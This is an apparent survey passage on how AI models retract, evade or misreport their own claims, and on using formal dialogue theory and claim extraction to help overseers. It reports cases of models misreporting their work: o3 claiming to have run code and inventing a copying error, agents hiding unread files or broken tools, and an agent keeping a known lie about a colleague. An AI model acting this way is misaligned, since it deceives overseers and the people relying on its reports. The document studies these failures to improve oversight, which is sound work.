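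The study covers short factual answers and excludes models that reason at length before replying, because those often write "wait, no" and try another answer. A model's beliefs can also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation about chakras could make false answers look true inside a model. The shift partly reversed when they added an exchange in which the user said the model had been undergoing evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. A model might therefore retract a claim when asked to review its work, even if it would not have done so a moment earlier.

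A model may believe that its claim is false and still not correct it. In *Trilemma* (2026), an agent running on a DeepSeek V4 model represented an employee called Alice in a group discussion about who should take which task. The agent told the group that Alice had never done a staged rollout, although she had said she had done two. Three minutes later it reasoned that it should not have lied, considered correcting the message publicly, and left it in place because it was useful. A colleague then cited the false claim as the reason the task didn't suit Alice, and another agent repeated it to its own employer. Alice's agent was candid with Alice throughout. In this single case, the model recognised the falsehood and chose not to tell the group, which is the explanation that Yang and Jia rejected for their small models.

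### Saying "you're right" and changing nothing

*Clarification Is Not Correction* measures acknowledgement and revision separately. In its opening illustration, a user asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a rollout failed. The assistant agrees and adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a board presentation and plays down the failure as a learning moment.

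The main experiments tested two Gemini 2.5 models on 290 writing, planning and coding tasks of this kind. Each task began with an ambiguous request, which the user later clarified. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models, also judged whether each reply acknowledged the clarification in words and whether the work itself changed.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
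| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | −10.3 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | +3.1 |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | +7.1 |

These totals give only a range for how often a reply did one without the other. In coding, between 7.1 and 13.6 per cent of replies acknowledged the clarification without revising the work. In writing, between 10.3 and 16 per cent revised the work without acknowledging the clarification. One model acknowledged clarifications slightly more often than it revised the work, and the other did the reverse, so there was no general tendency to acknowledge more than was done.

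The paper attributes the coding result to early assumptions that get built into a program's structure, where local edits won't remove them. In a small follow-up, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised the success rate from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent and removed all measured traces of the old interpretation. When a report rests on a withdrawn claim, an overseer could similarly try asking for a new report instead of an edited one.

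In these cases, users were correcting the model about what they had meant, not disputing facts. A user is the authority on what a request meant, so the model has no reason to resist the correction. If it sometimes still fails to carry out the change, its agreement in a factual dispute deserves at least as much checking.

Newer models seem better at coding tasks. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 per cent accuracy on these tasks in every multi-turn condition, including those where the user proposed a change and then accepted or rejected it. Accuracy fell further in database work, mathematics and tasks that involved taking actions. Across all eight models, even a clarification that left the task unchanged lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so some apparent failures to revise may be due only to the longer conversation. The study measured whether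 the final work was right, but did not compare it with what the models said about it.

A model can also admit a problem and carry on within a single reply. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,600 mathematics problems that had no definite answer, often because some information was missing. The models handled between 18 and 45 per cent of them properly. Many of the wrong replies pointed out the problem and then gave a number anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 70 per cent of its wrong replies, GPT-4o in 60 per cent and Phi-4 in 42 per cent. (The classifier that counted these mentions was only 75 per cent accurate, so the figures are rough.)

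The researchers then questioned every answer, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" GPT-4o kept its original wrong answer to these unanswerable problems 73 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the wording. A DeepSeek model corrected itself about half the time. An overseer searching the replies for words of doubt would have found plenty, but many of them were attached to answers that the model went on to defend.

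### Admissions that readers miss

Even a sincere correction does little good if the reader doesn't notice it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond when a user's request contains a false statement. The researchers took these statements from exam questions and put them into ordinary requests, such as a student asking for search terms or a professor asking for papers. They ran the tests in five languages and labelled individual phrases in each reply instead of giving the whole reply one verdict.

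The models pushed back in 65.3 per cent of replies. Usually fewer than half of those contained an explicit refutation, such as "this is incorrect". The rest used softer wording, such as calling a statement "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4 per cent of all replies, the model mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1 per cent of its replies. The replies averaged 47 lines, of which two or three contained pushback.

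The researchers had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among the English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers called the false statement inaccurate just 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.7 per cent after indirect pushback. The Chinese speakers' ratings fell significantly only when the reply first affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly.

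The false statements came from users, so the study doesn't show how models word admissions of their own mistakes. But a model could easily bury a retraction in the same way. A careful coding scheme might count "The cardiovascular picture is more nuanced than the summary suggested" as an acknowledgement, even if a hospital manager skimming the report still believed that the drug prevents heart attacks. An overseer could apply a stricter test and count an acknowledgement only if a reader could say afterwards which claim the model had withdrawn.

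### Rewriting what was said

A model that acknowledges a change also has to describe the conversation, and it may do so wrongly. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

In "utterance effacement", the model restates the other person's words with altered content, as if confirming them. Bensen gives an example from one of his own coding sessions. He wrote that at some future point "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but that today he needed to escape a frustrating loop. The model replied, "Got it," and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", which ruled out work that Bensen had only postponed.

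In "genitive dissociation", the model disowns its earlier contribution. Bensen had written a document with a model and asked it whether "we" were sneaking other material into the methodology section. The model agreed that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section", though by Bensen's account both of them had put it there. This example is weaker because it rests on one pronoun, but it matters who made a claim when someone has to answer for it.

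A model could use either move to escape the drug-trial dispute. It could write, "As you noted, the drug prevents heart attacks," making the analyst responsible for the model's own claim. Or it could restate the objection as a question about whether blood pressure fell, then answer that question. Bensen also warns that an altered version can pass into a summary and then into the next session, where nobody has the original words to compare it with.

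Asking another model to spot the change may not help. Bensen showed the coding exchange to models from ten families in 40 sessions. On first reading, the model noticed that something was wrong in 16 sessions but identified the reversal in none. The models found the relevant passages after general follow-up questions in 11 sessions, needed Bensen to direct them to the specific clauses in 21, and never fully located them in eight. In an earlier set of informal chats, though, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to have recognised the problem at the first step. Only Bensen scored the sessions, he revised the questions along the way, and all 40 sessions used the same exchange. The experiment can't show how common such errors are, or how often a model would miss a plainer one.

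### Claiming actions that never happened

A model can misreport its actions as well as its words, and when questioned, it may give a new false account instead of admitting that the first was false. A well-known case involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes tests of an early version that had no tool for running code.

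In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a number that wasn't prime and said it had generated and tested it with Python code. When the user challenged the answer, the model blamed a mistake in copying the number into the chat.

The model had claimed that the number was prime and that it had run a program to check. The user's objection refuted the first claim and cast doubt on the second, because a working program would have rejected the number. The model openly withdrew the first claim but defended the second by adding a third, the copying mistake, which would explain how a genuine test could have led to a wrong number. Someone who scored only the number would record an honest correction and miss that the model still maintained its false claim to have run code.

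In another conversation, the model said that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Chowdhury and colleagues suggested that this happened partly because the model did not have access to its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to reconstruct a plausible explanation, such as having used a computer to find a prime number. That would explain the invented details, but an overseer still can't rely on them.

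OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by rewarding the model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Other models of that period had similar faults. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The models often hid the failure by guessing results or fabricating files, and telling them not to reduced this only slightly.

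Tests suggest that models newer than o3 still have the problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, and nothing was broken. The researchers checked each model's action log to see which files it had opened. They were lenient, counting a file as covered if the model had seen a single line found only in that file.

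The models left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Opus 5 had the lowest rate, at 59 per cent. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI's work on o3, were misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates probably overstate how often it happens in everyday work.

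The false reports also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for models that had opened every file. Models that admitted an incomplete review missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

Smyth and colleagues asked no follow-up questions, so their results don't show whether a current model would admit that it hadn't opened a file if a user named that file, or would invent an explanation as o3 did. An overseer with access to the log can check what the model did, then ask the model about the file to test whether it will admit the gap.

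## How formal dialogue theory handles commitment and retraction

To catch o3's invented copying mistake, a reader had to track three claims and notice that the model had withdrawn only one. Philosophers of argument worked out rules for tracking claims and withdrawals decades before language models existed. Much of their work goes back to *Fallacies* (1970), by the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin. According to teaching notes from McMaster University, Hamblin thought that formal logic could not explain faults such as begging the question, because an argument can have this fault and still be valid. He instead studied whole dialogues, with rules about what each speaker may say next and a record of what each has accepted so far.

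### Commitments instead of beliefs

Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, quotes Hamblin's definition of commitment, under which speakers are committed to a statement if they make it, if they agree to it when someone else makes it, or if it clearly follows from other statements they have made or accepted. An AI system that claims a drug prevents heart attacks in all patients is therefore also committed to the claim that the drug prevents heart attacks in patients over 80, even if it never mentions that age group.

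Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, illustrates the gap between commitment and belief with a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty. Judging by commitments is convenient for an overseer because a transcript shows what a model has said, whereas Yang and Jia had to train a probe to estimate what their models treated as true. However, a commitment store can't show whether a model is lying.

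In systems like Hamblin's, two speakers take turns, and either can retract a statement by saying "No commitment" to it. Asking "Why A?" doesn't change the asker's store of commitments, but the other speaker can then only repeat A, give up A, or offer a statement B together with "if B, then A", so they can't reply "I only meant C".

In a 1979 system by Jim Mackenzie, a student of Hamblin's, silence implies consent, so each claim also enters the hearer's store and stays there until the hearer challenges it. An analyst who skimmed a 40-page report would be committed to every claim they didn't challenge. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an AI explains its decisions to a user. Its stores keep every statement, and neither side can retract anything, which suits a dialogue that aims only at understanding.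 An overseer who wants to know what a model still claims needs a store that allows retraction.

Hamblin did not require a commitment store to be consistent. If a speaker is committed to both A and not-A, the other speaker can say "Resolve A", and the first must then give up one of them. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, illustrates this with a man who says that he never answers questions. The questioner asks whether that is his answer, and he says it is. When she points out that he has just answered a question, he weakens his claim to "Well, sometimes."

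*Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies* (Krabbe, 1990) gives two reasons not to ban inconsistency from a dialogue. One purpose of a dialogue is to expose hidden inconsistencies, which is impossible if nobody may express them. People must also be able to apply the rule, and in a language as rich as predicate logic no mechanical test can always tell whether a set of statements is inconsistent. The logician Gottlob Frege published a system for arithmetic without noticing that it was inconsistent, which Bertrand Russell later showed. An inconsistent commitment store is therefore a reason for an overseer to ask the model which statement it will give up, not evidence of bad faith.

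### When a speaker may retract

Retraction is a main theme of *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. According to Krabbe, a discussion breaks down if one speaker admits a premise, listens to the argument built on it and then takes the admission back. Yet the speakers can settle a disagreement only if one of them gives up the claim or the other gives up the doubt about it.

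Walton and Krabbe hold that the rules for commitment and retraction depend on the dialogue's purpose. Persuasion aims to resolve a difference of opinion, negotiation to reach a deal, deliberation to decide what to do, and inquiry to establish what is true. Information-seeking and quarrels are also types of dialogue. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains that retraction is restricted in an inquiry because the participants try to build only on premises they have already established. Deliberation can allow retraction more freely.

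A single conversation with a model can call for both loose and strict rules on retraction. While the model is helping a hospital think of drugs to consider, it can drop a suggestion freely. When it summarises a trial for a purchasing decision, stricter rules make more sense because other people will rely on what it writes.

Persuasion comes in two forms. A **rigorous** dialogue concerns one issue, uses only commitments that the speakers have stated, and allows no retraction except the one that ends it. In a **permissive** dialogue, the speakers explore what they really think and can change their minds, usually with some penalty. Walton and Krabbe place rigorous dialogues inside a permissive one. If the analyst thinks that a conclusion follows from what the model has already accepted, and the model won't concede it, the analyst can demand a rigorous dialogue on that point. If the analyst wins,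 the model has to concede the conclusion, and can later retract it only by also retracting one of the statements that the analyst used to win.

The rules also depend on how a speaker took on the commitment. A speaker must defend a claim on request, but a concession only lets the other side use the statement in argument. Some concessions are easy to withdraw, and others need a reason. An "axiom" is a concession that both sides have agreed to keep throughout the dialogue, so retracting it means abandoning the dialogue. An analyst can address goalpost-moving by agreeing with the model on a standard of evidence as an axiom. If the model later changes the standard, the analyst can point out that it is leaving the original dialogue.

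Retracting a reason also removes the reasons that worked together with it and any reasons offered in support of it, but leaves independent reasons in place. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the good skating weather will last, because John told him that the almanac says so. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter stops relying on it and points to weather reports instead. John's reliability then no longer matters, because his word supported the forecast only if the almanac was right.

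A matching rule requires a speaker who accepts all the premises of the other side's argument to accept its conclusion, so a speaker who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. If the analyst accepted that the drug lowers blood pressure and that any drug that does so prevents heart attacks, the analyst could no longer doubt that this drug prevents them.

**Dark-side commitments** are commitments a speaker holds but has not stated in the dialogue. Other people infer them from the speaker's background, behaviour or remarks elsewhere, and the speaker may be unaware of them. Krabbe's 1990 paper borrows an example from Walton. George, a committed socialist, is so tired of postal strikes that he wants private enterprise to take over the Post Office. His friend Bob points out that this conflicts with socialism, and George may have to modify one view or the other. Under one rule Krabbe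 suggests, a speaker who admits to a dark-side commitment can't retract it for the rest of that dialogue.

For a language model, answers given in other conversations would count as dark-side commitments, and questioning copies of the model is one way to reveal them. But allowing such commitments gives up part of what made Hamblin's approach attractive. Prakken notes that they are hard to model on a computer and that they prevent anyone from determining which moves are legal from public information alone.

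### Prakken's moves and replies

Prakken's review lists the moves most persuasion systems share and describes a system he published in 2000 and 2005. The table shows each move's usual effect on the speaker's commitment store and the replies his system allows.

| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Replies that attack it | Replies that give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Adds p | Ask why p | Concede p |
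| Ask why p | None | Give an argument for p | Retract p |
| Argue p, since q | Adds q and p | Ask why q, or give a counterargument strong enough to defeat it | Concede q or concede p |
| Concede p | Adds p | None | None |
| Retract p | Removes p | None | None |

The system also tracks who is ahead. A move stands if the other speaker has conceded it or if every attack on it has failed. Otherwise it falls. The speaker who made the opening claim is ahead as long as that claim stands. One version allows a move only if defeating its target would put the speaker ahead, which makes it hard to change the subject.

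Prakken concedes that this restriction keeps his system from representing some kinds of questioning well. In his example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and whether all students are away then. Each question seems pointless until the last one reveals the problem with her story. Older systems can represent this kind of questioning because they let a speaker ask almost anything, but their dialogues are less focused.

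Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded the pragma-dialectical school of argumentation in Amsterdam, wrote their rules as a code of conduct for reasonable discussion. Their burden-of-proof rule, which Walton quotes, obliges anyone who advances a standpoint to defend it on request. Another rule, which equivocation breaks, forbids unclear or confusingly ambiguous language and requires each side to interpret the other's words carefully. A rule about the outcome requires speakers to withdraw a standpoint they fail to defend, and doubters to drop their doubts after a successful defence. A motte-and-bailey retreat breaks this rule because the speaker neither defends the strong claim nor withdraws it.

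### A retreat in the record

The drug-trial dispute shows how a store exposes such a retreat. Four letters stand for the statements:

- **S:** buying the drug will reduce the hospital's spending on cardiac care.
- **H:** the trial shows that the drug prevents heart attacks.
- **B:** the drug lowers blood pressure.
- **N:** nine patients on the drug and ten on the placebo had heart attacks.

The table follows Prakken's rules, but leaves out the unstated links between reasons and conclusions.

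| Turn | Move | Model's store | Analyst's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model claims S. | S | Empty |
| 2 | The analyst asks why S. | S | Empty |
| 3 | The model argues S, since H. | S, H | Empty |
| 4 | The analyst asks why H. | S, H | Empty |
| 5 | The model argues H, since B. | S, H, B | Empty |
| 6 | The analyst concedes B, but argues that H is false, since N. | S, H, B | B, N, not H |
| 7 | The model concedes N and says that it only ever meant B. | S, H, B, N | B, N, not H |
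| 8 | The analyst asks whether the model still claims H. | S, H, B, N | B, N, not H |
| 7, done openly | The model concedes N, retracts H and claims B again. | S, B, N | B, N, not H |

The retreat becomes visible at turn 7, when the model says it only meant B, even though H has been in its commitment store since turn 3 and the model has not retracted it. The store also makes it possible to distinguish two uses of the fall in blood pressure. The model offers it at turn 5 as a reason for H, which is a weak argument but a legal move, and at turn 7 as a replacement for H.

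In the open version, B leaves the store with H because the model had offered B only as a reason for H, so the model has to claim B again. S stays, even though the model has lost its only argument for it. Krabbe's rule removes the reasons behind a retracted claim but not the conclusions the speaker drew from it. This is weaker than the third condition for a legitimate change, which requires the model to withdraw whatever rested on the old claim. Under these rules, an analyst would have to ask "Why S?" again, and the model would then have to find another argument or retract S too.

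A speaker may also want to weaken a claim without giving it up. McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *Risk Agoras*, designed a system for debates about whether a chemical causes cancer, in which speakers label each claim with a degree of support, such as "confirmed", "probable" or "plausible". They can retract a claim, change its label, or openly qualify their argument by adding an assumption. The model could lower H from "confirmed" to "plausible", and everyone would see the change. Speakers must also retract a claim before asserting its opposite. That rule would not catch turn 7, because "lowers blood pressure" doesn't contradict "prevents heart attacks".

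### Where the rules fall short

If speakers can retract claims without restriction, they can escape refutation. Walton points out that a player in one of Hamblin's games could answer "No commitment" to every question. To discourage this, he proposes a penalty for players who deny a dark-side commitment. The statement moves into their public store, where the other side can use it and they may not be able to retract it at once. Questioners can also abuse the rules, by asking "why" about every reason they receive. Prakken describes a remedy in which a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so the questioner must argue against the claim.

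The rules also permit capitulation. In another of Krabbe's skating dialogues, Peter says that the weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this as a successful discussion, because the two now agree and a speaker who gives in doesn't have to say why. By this standard, a model that abandons a correct answer after "Are you sure?" has done nothing wrong. To detect capitulation, an overseer would also have to record what evidence or argument, if any, came between the claim and the retraction.

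Banning retraction has the opposite fault, because it can force a speaker to keep defending a mistake. This can happen in a medieval exercise that Hamblin turned into a formal game. *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation* (Pavlova, 2017) explains the original rules. A respondent accepts an opening statement, then has to concede whatever follows from it and from the answers already given. The respondent's knowledge of the facts counts only when a new statement neither follows from the earlier ones nor conflicts with them. The exercise is good training in consistency, but an AI system that accepted a false opening statement could follow every rule and never correct it.

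Walton and Krabbe try to avoid both faults by making retraction possible but, in Krabbe's words, "just a bit costly". They don't specify how hard retraction should be. Making it hard enough to stop a model from dodging questions might also stop the model from admitting an error, and the theory gives no way to calculate where one problem ends and the other begins.

A more basic difficulty is that the rules apply to propositions, while people and models produce sentences. The table lists H at turn 3 because someone had already decided that the model's words meant H. When the model says at turn 7 that it only meant B, it is in effect disputing that entry. Krabbe sets such disputes aside. He writes that the problem of retraction remains even if the speakers' commitments are properly registered, and is not about whether someone said a certain thing. An overseer's argument with a model, however,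 is often about whether the model said a certain thing.

Detecting equivocation also depends on how the record assigns letters to claims, and the rules don't determine which assignment is right. For example, an argument might use "the drug is effective" to mean first that it lowers blood pressure and later that it prevents heart attacks. The argument will look valid if the record uses one letter for both meanings, but the gap is obvious if each meaning has its own letter.

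Hamblin thought that an expression's meaning comes from the broad pattern of its use. That favours H at turn 3, because the model used its statement to predict a saving that B alone would not explain. But as *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) notes, Hamblin also accepted that a person's use of language can be too unsystematic for questions of meaning to have an answer. If the model had written only that the results were "encouraging for cardiac patients" and drawn no conclusion from it, nobody could confidently say which letter to enter.

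## Building a record of claims from free conversation

An overseer who follows thousands of conversations needs software to match each sentence to a claim, which was done by hand in the drug-trial table. Most available tools come from fact-checking, where a program breaks a long answer into separate claims and looks for evidence on each. Tracking commitments requires more precision, because a small change of wording that hardly matters to a fact-checker may be the shift the overseer is looking for.

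### One reply, step by step

Suppose the record already contains two claims from the drug-trial model's summary. C1 is "The trial shows that the drug prevents heart attacks," and C2 is "Buying the drug will reduce the hospital's spending on cardiac care." When the analyst asks why it expects a saving, the model replies, "In the trial it prevented heart attacks in patients who took it as prescribed, probably by lowering their blood pressure. So the hospital should spend less on cardiac care within a year."

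The first step is to split the reply into claims. This one makes three, about heart attacks (C3), blood pressure (C4) and spending (C5). Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting has no natural end. A sentence about plastic-bag bans in California and New York makes two claims, but someone could also extract "California exists" from it. It is sensible to stop once the analyst could dispute each claim separately.

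The next step is to restore each claim's context, so "it" becomes "the drug" and "the trial" becomes "the one-year trial with 800 patients". Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, puts most inferred words in brackets so that readers can tell them from the speaker's own. It also checks for ambiguity. "Should" in C5 could express a forecast or a recommendation, but the analyst had asked about an expected saving, so here it is a forecast. When the context can't settle the meaning, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. An overseer would do better to keep the sentence and list both readings, because the speaker could later claim to have meant either one.

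C3 has a qualifier, "in patients who took it as prescribed", and C5 has another, "within a year". *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores qualifiers in separate fields. Its system reduces a claim to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France", "has population of" and "64.5 million", then attaches the year and the exclusion of overseas departments as qualifiers. An overseer can then see when the core of a claim has stayed the same but a new restriction has been added.

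The word "probably" applies only to C4. An extractor that drops it turns a guess into a firm claim, and one that attaches it to C3 makes the model look more cautious about heart attacks than it was. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting uncertainty markers such as "I'm fairly sure" and "my tentative answer is". Storing the phrase is safer than converting it to a percentage the model never gave.

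The software has to look at the preceding turns to classify each move. C3 answers the question "why?", so under Prakken's rules it is a reason for C2, but the same words at the start of a conversation would be a plain claim.

The last two steps connect the new entries to the rest of the record. C3 resembles C1 but covers fewer patients, and C5 resembles C2 but adds a deadline and replaces "will" with "should". The record should therefore link the claims in each pair and keep both. The word "so" shows that C5 depends on C3. C4 also depends on C3, because the drug can't prevent heart attacks by lowering blood pressure unless it prevents them.

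| Entry | Claim with context restored | Qualifier | Stated confidence | Move | Resembles | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | The drug prevented heart attacks in the 800-patient trial | Patients who took it as prescribed | None | Reason for C2 | C1 | Nothing stated |
| C4 | The drug did this by lowering blood pressure | The same patients | "probably" | Claim | Nothing | C3 |
| C5 | The hospital will spend less on cardiac care if it buys the drug | Within a year | "should" | Claim | C2 | C3 |

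Each entry also needs the exact words it was drawn from. *PaperTrail* (2026), which extracts claims from answers about scientific papers, has its model return the passage that expresses each claim and any passages offered in support.

### How often extraction goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four with GPT-4o. They measured whether each claim followed from its source, and how many of the source's checkable details the claims covered. They also estimated how often a claim had lost context that mattered, by fact-checking it with and without the missing context and comparing the results. The last column gives the share of claims that passed this test when the evidence came from Google.

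| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable details covered | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

An extractor can score well in the first column and still lose detail, because a vague claim follows from a precise one. If the American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes, it follows that it has "numerous stars and stripes". Similarly, an extractor could reduce "prevents heart attacks" to "affects the risk of heart attacks" and pass the test, even though it weakened the model's claim. The lost detail would show up in the second column, where Claimify missed about one checkable detail in eight and VeriScore missed almost half.

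Fact-checking tools also discard statements that nobody can verify. "The hospital should buy the drug" is a recommendation, so Claimify would leave it out, although it may be the commitment that matters most to the analyst.

Liu and colleagues tested their extractor on GPT-4's long answers about subjects such as business and virology. Two model judges rated 98 to 99 per cent of its claims as preserving the meaning of the source, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for a method that used triples without qualifiers. The judges flagged misused qualifiers at rates of only 1 to 2 per cent, but their agreement on which ones were wrong was moderate (about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a separate test on short claims, models did better when they checked the original sentence directly than when they split it first. One model's overall score was 87.6 without splitting and 83.5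 with Liu and colleagues' method, so splitting can evidently lose or distort information even when the extractor is good.

People have checked some extractors by hand. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims. One claim misstated its source, 13 made no sense on their own, and the extractor had missed three others. In *VetScore* (2026), a hand check of claims extracted from answers to veterinary questions found problems in 11 of 120 passages, including five slight changes of meaning.

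Those five changes had little effect on *VetScore*'s ratings of factual accuracy, but they would matter more to an overseer comparing an early statement with a later one, because the extractor could change the meaning of either. At a rate of five in 120 for each statement, about 8 per cent of comparisons would include at least one altered claim. If models seldom revise their claims silently, many of the apparent revisions would be extraction errors.

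These figures come from single answers, and conversation adds other difficulties. For example, if the analyst asks, "Does that hold for patients over 80?" and the model replies, "Yes," the model has made a new claim, but the content of that claim is entirely in the question.

### PERSUASIO: commitments in live debates

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* describes PERSUASIO, a platform that keeps commitment stores during debates between people and models. A language model labels each sentence as one of Prakken's five moves or as a neutral question. Further model calls update the stores under his rules. Before the platform adds a claim or reason, one call checks whether the speaker's store already contains something similar. If it does, the platform discards the new sentence. After a retraction, another call picks out the entries to remove. A speaker loses by retracting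 their own opening claim or conceding their opponent's.

The researchers tested the labelling on 60 sentences, with up to ten examples of each move. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of true cases the model found. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium all averaged between 0.60 and 0.62 out of 1. Much of the confusion was between "why" challenges and neutral questions, which don't change a commitment store. Without those two categories, GPT-4o scored only about 0.75. Mistakes among the remaining moves are more serious, since a missed retraction leaves a withdrawn claim in the store and a concession detected by mistake can end the debate.

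The platform ran 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. In 144 of them both speakers were models, in 36 a person faced a model, and in 12 both speakers were people. The 13 human debaters were computer science undergraduates. Each of the three models debated as a single agent, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also retrieve arguments from a database.

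Separately, 3,234 crowdworkers read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine versions of the models ranked above every student. When the researchers instead ranked the debaters by who won under the formal rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first. The GPT-4o team with retrieval fell from first place to thirteenth, and the equivalent Grok 3 team from second to fourteenth. The student whom the crowdworkers found least persuasive came tenth under the rules.

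A reader's impression is therefore a poor guide to who would win under the rules. It is less clear that the winners argued better. PERSUASIO had no neutral referee, and a model lost only if it judged that it had conceded or retracted the decisive claim. This favored models that never admitted defeat over models that honestly gave up a bad position. The teams' instructions also ranked concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves. The formal ranking is suggestive at best, since it rests on one topic and 22 debaters, with no tests of statistical significance.

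The platform has no separate move for narrowing a claim. If a debater writes, "I only meant patients who took the drug as prescribed," the labeller has to mark it as a claim, a retraction or another move that fits even less well.

### A map of what rests on what

PERSUASIO's stores list commitments, but an overseer also needs to know which conclusions depend on a withdrawn claim. The system in *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records these dependencies. A language model called the Interpreter translates each message into one or more of eight operations. Ordinary software then applies the operations to a dependency map, which lists the claims, what each depends on, and whether each is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. The examples below are from the drug trial.

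| Operation | Effect on the map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds a reported fact | "Blood pressure fell in the drug group." |
| Hypothesize | Adds a tentative claim and what it rests on | "The drug may prevent heart attacks." |
| Support | Adds evidence to an existing claim | "An earlier trial found the same effect." |
| Undermine | Records an objection and weakens the claim | "The two groups had similar numbers of heart attacks." |
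| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned | "I withdraw the claim about heart attacks." |
| Expand awareness | Introduces a possibility that nobody had considered | "Some patients may have stopped taking the drug." |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as settled | "We agree that the drug lowers blood pressure." |
| Question | Lists something that still needs an explanation | "Why did blood pressure fall on the placebo too?" |

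When the model makes a new statement, the system finds the matching entry in the map and follows its links back through every entry it depends on. It accepts the statement only if every entry along the way is active or resolved. Otherwise, it flags the statement for another attempt, a retraction or human review.

The same links, followed in reverse, show what a retraction affects. For a withdrawn claim b, the search builds up a set A:

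A(0) = every claim that rests directly on b

A(k + 1) = A(k), plus every claim that rests on something in A(k)

The search stops when a round adds nothing. In the earlier dispute, the predicted saving S rested on H, the claim about heart attacks. Suppose the recommendation to buy the drug rested on S. Withdrawing H then puts S in A(0) and the recommendation in A(1). The search therefore finds the dependent conclusions that Krabbe's rule left in place.

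The search lists claims for the overseer to re-examine but doesn't withdraw them, and some may survive. If the model had also supported S with evidence that patients on the drug spend less time in hospital, S would appear on the list after H was withdrawn, even though that evidence still supported it.

He and his colleagues tested whether the map helped five language models answer questions about information that had changed. ReviseQA contains 930 logic problems, each with seven successive edits. MemAB-FC is a stream of up to 18,332 numbered facts. Later facts replace more than a third of them, and some questions require the model to combine several facts. The comparison system retrieved passages by their similarity to the question, so it could return old and current facts together. In the first version of the test, the map received its updates in the structured form the benchmarks supply.

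| Test | Retrieval, range over five models | Dependency map, range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits both right | 36–51% | 51–63% |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits right | 12–28% | 16–35% |
| MemAB-FC, one fact needed | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| MemAB-FC, several facts needed | 4–13% | 64–74% |

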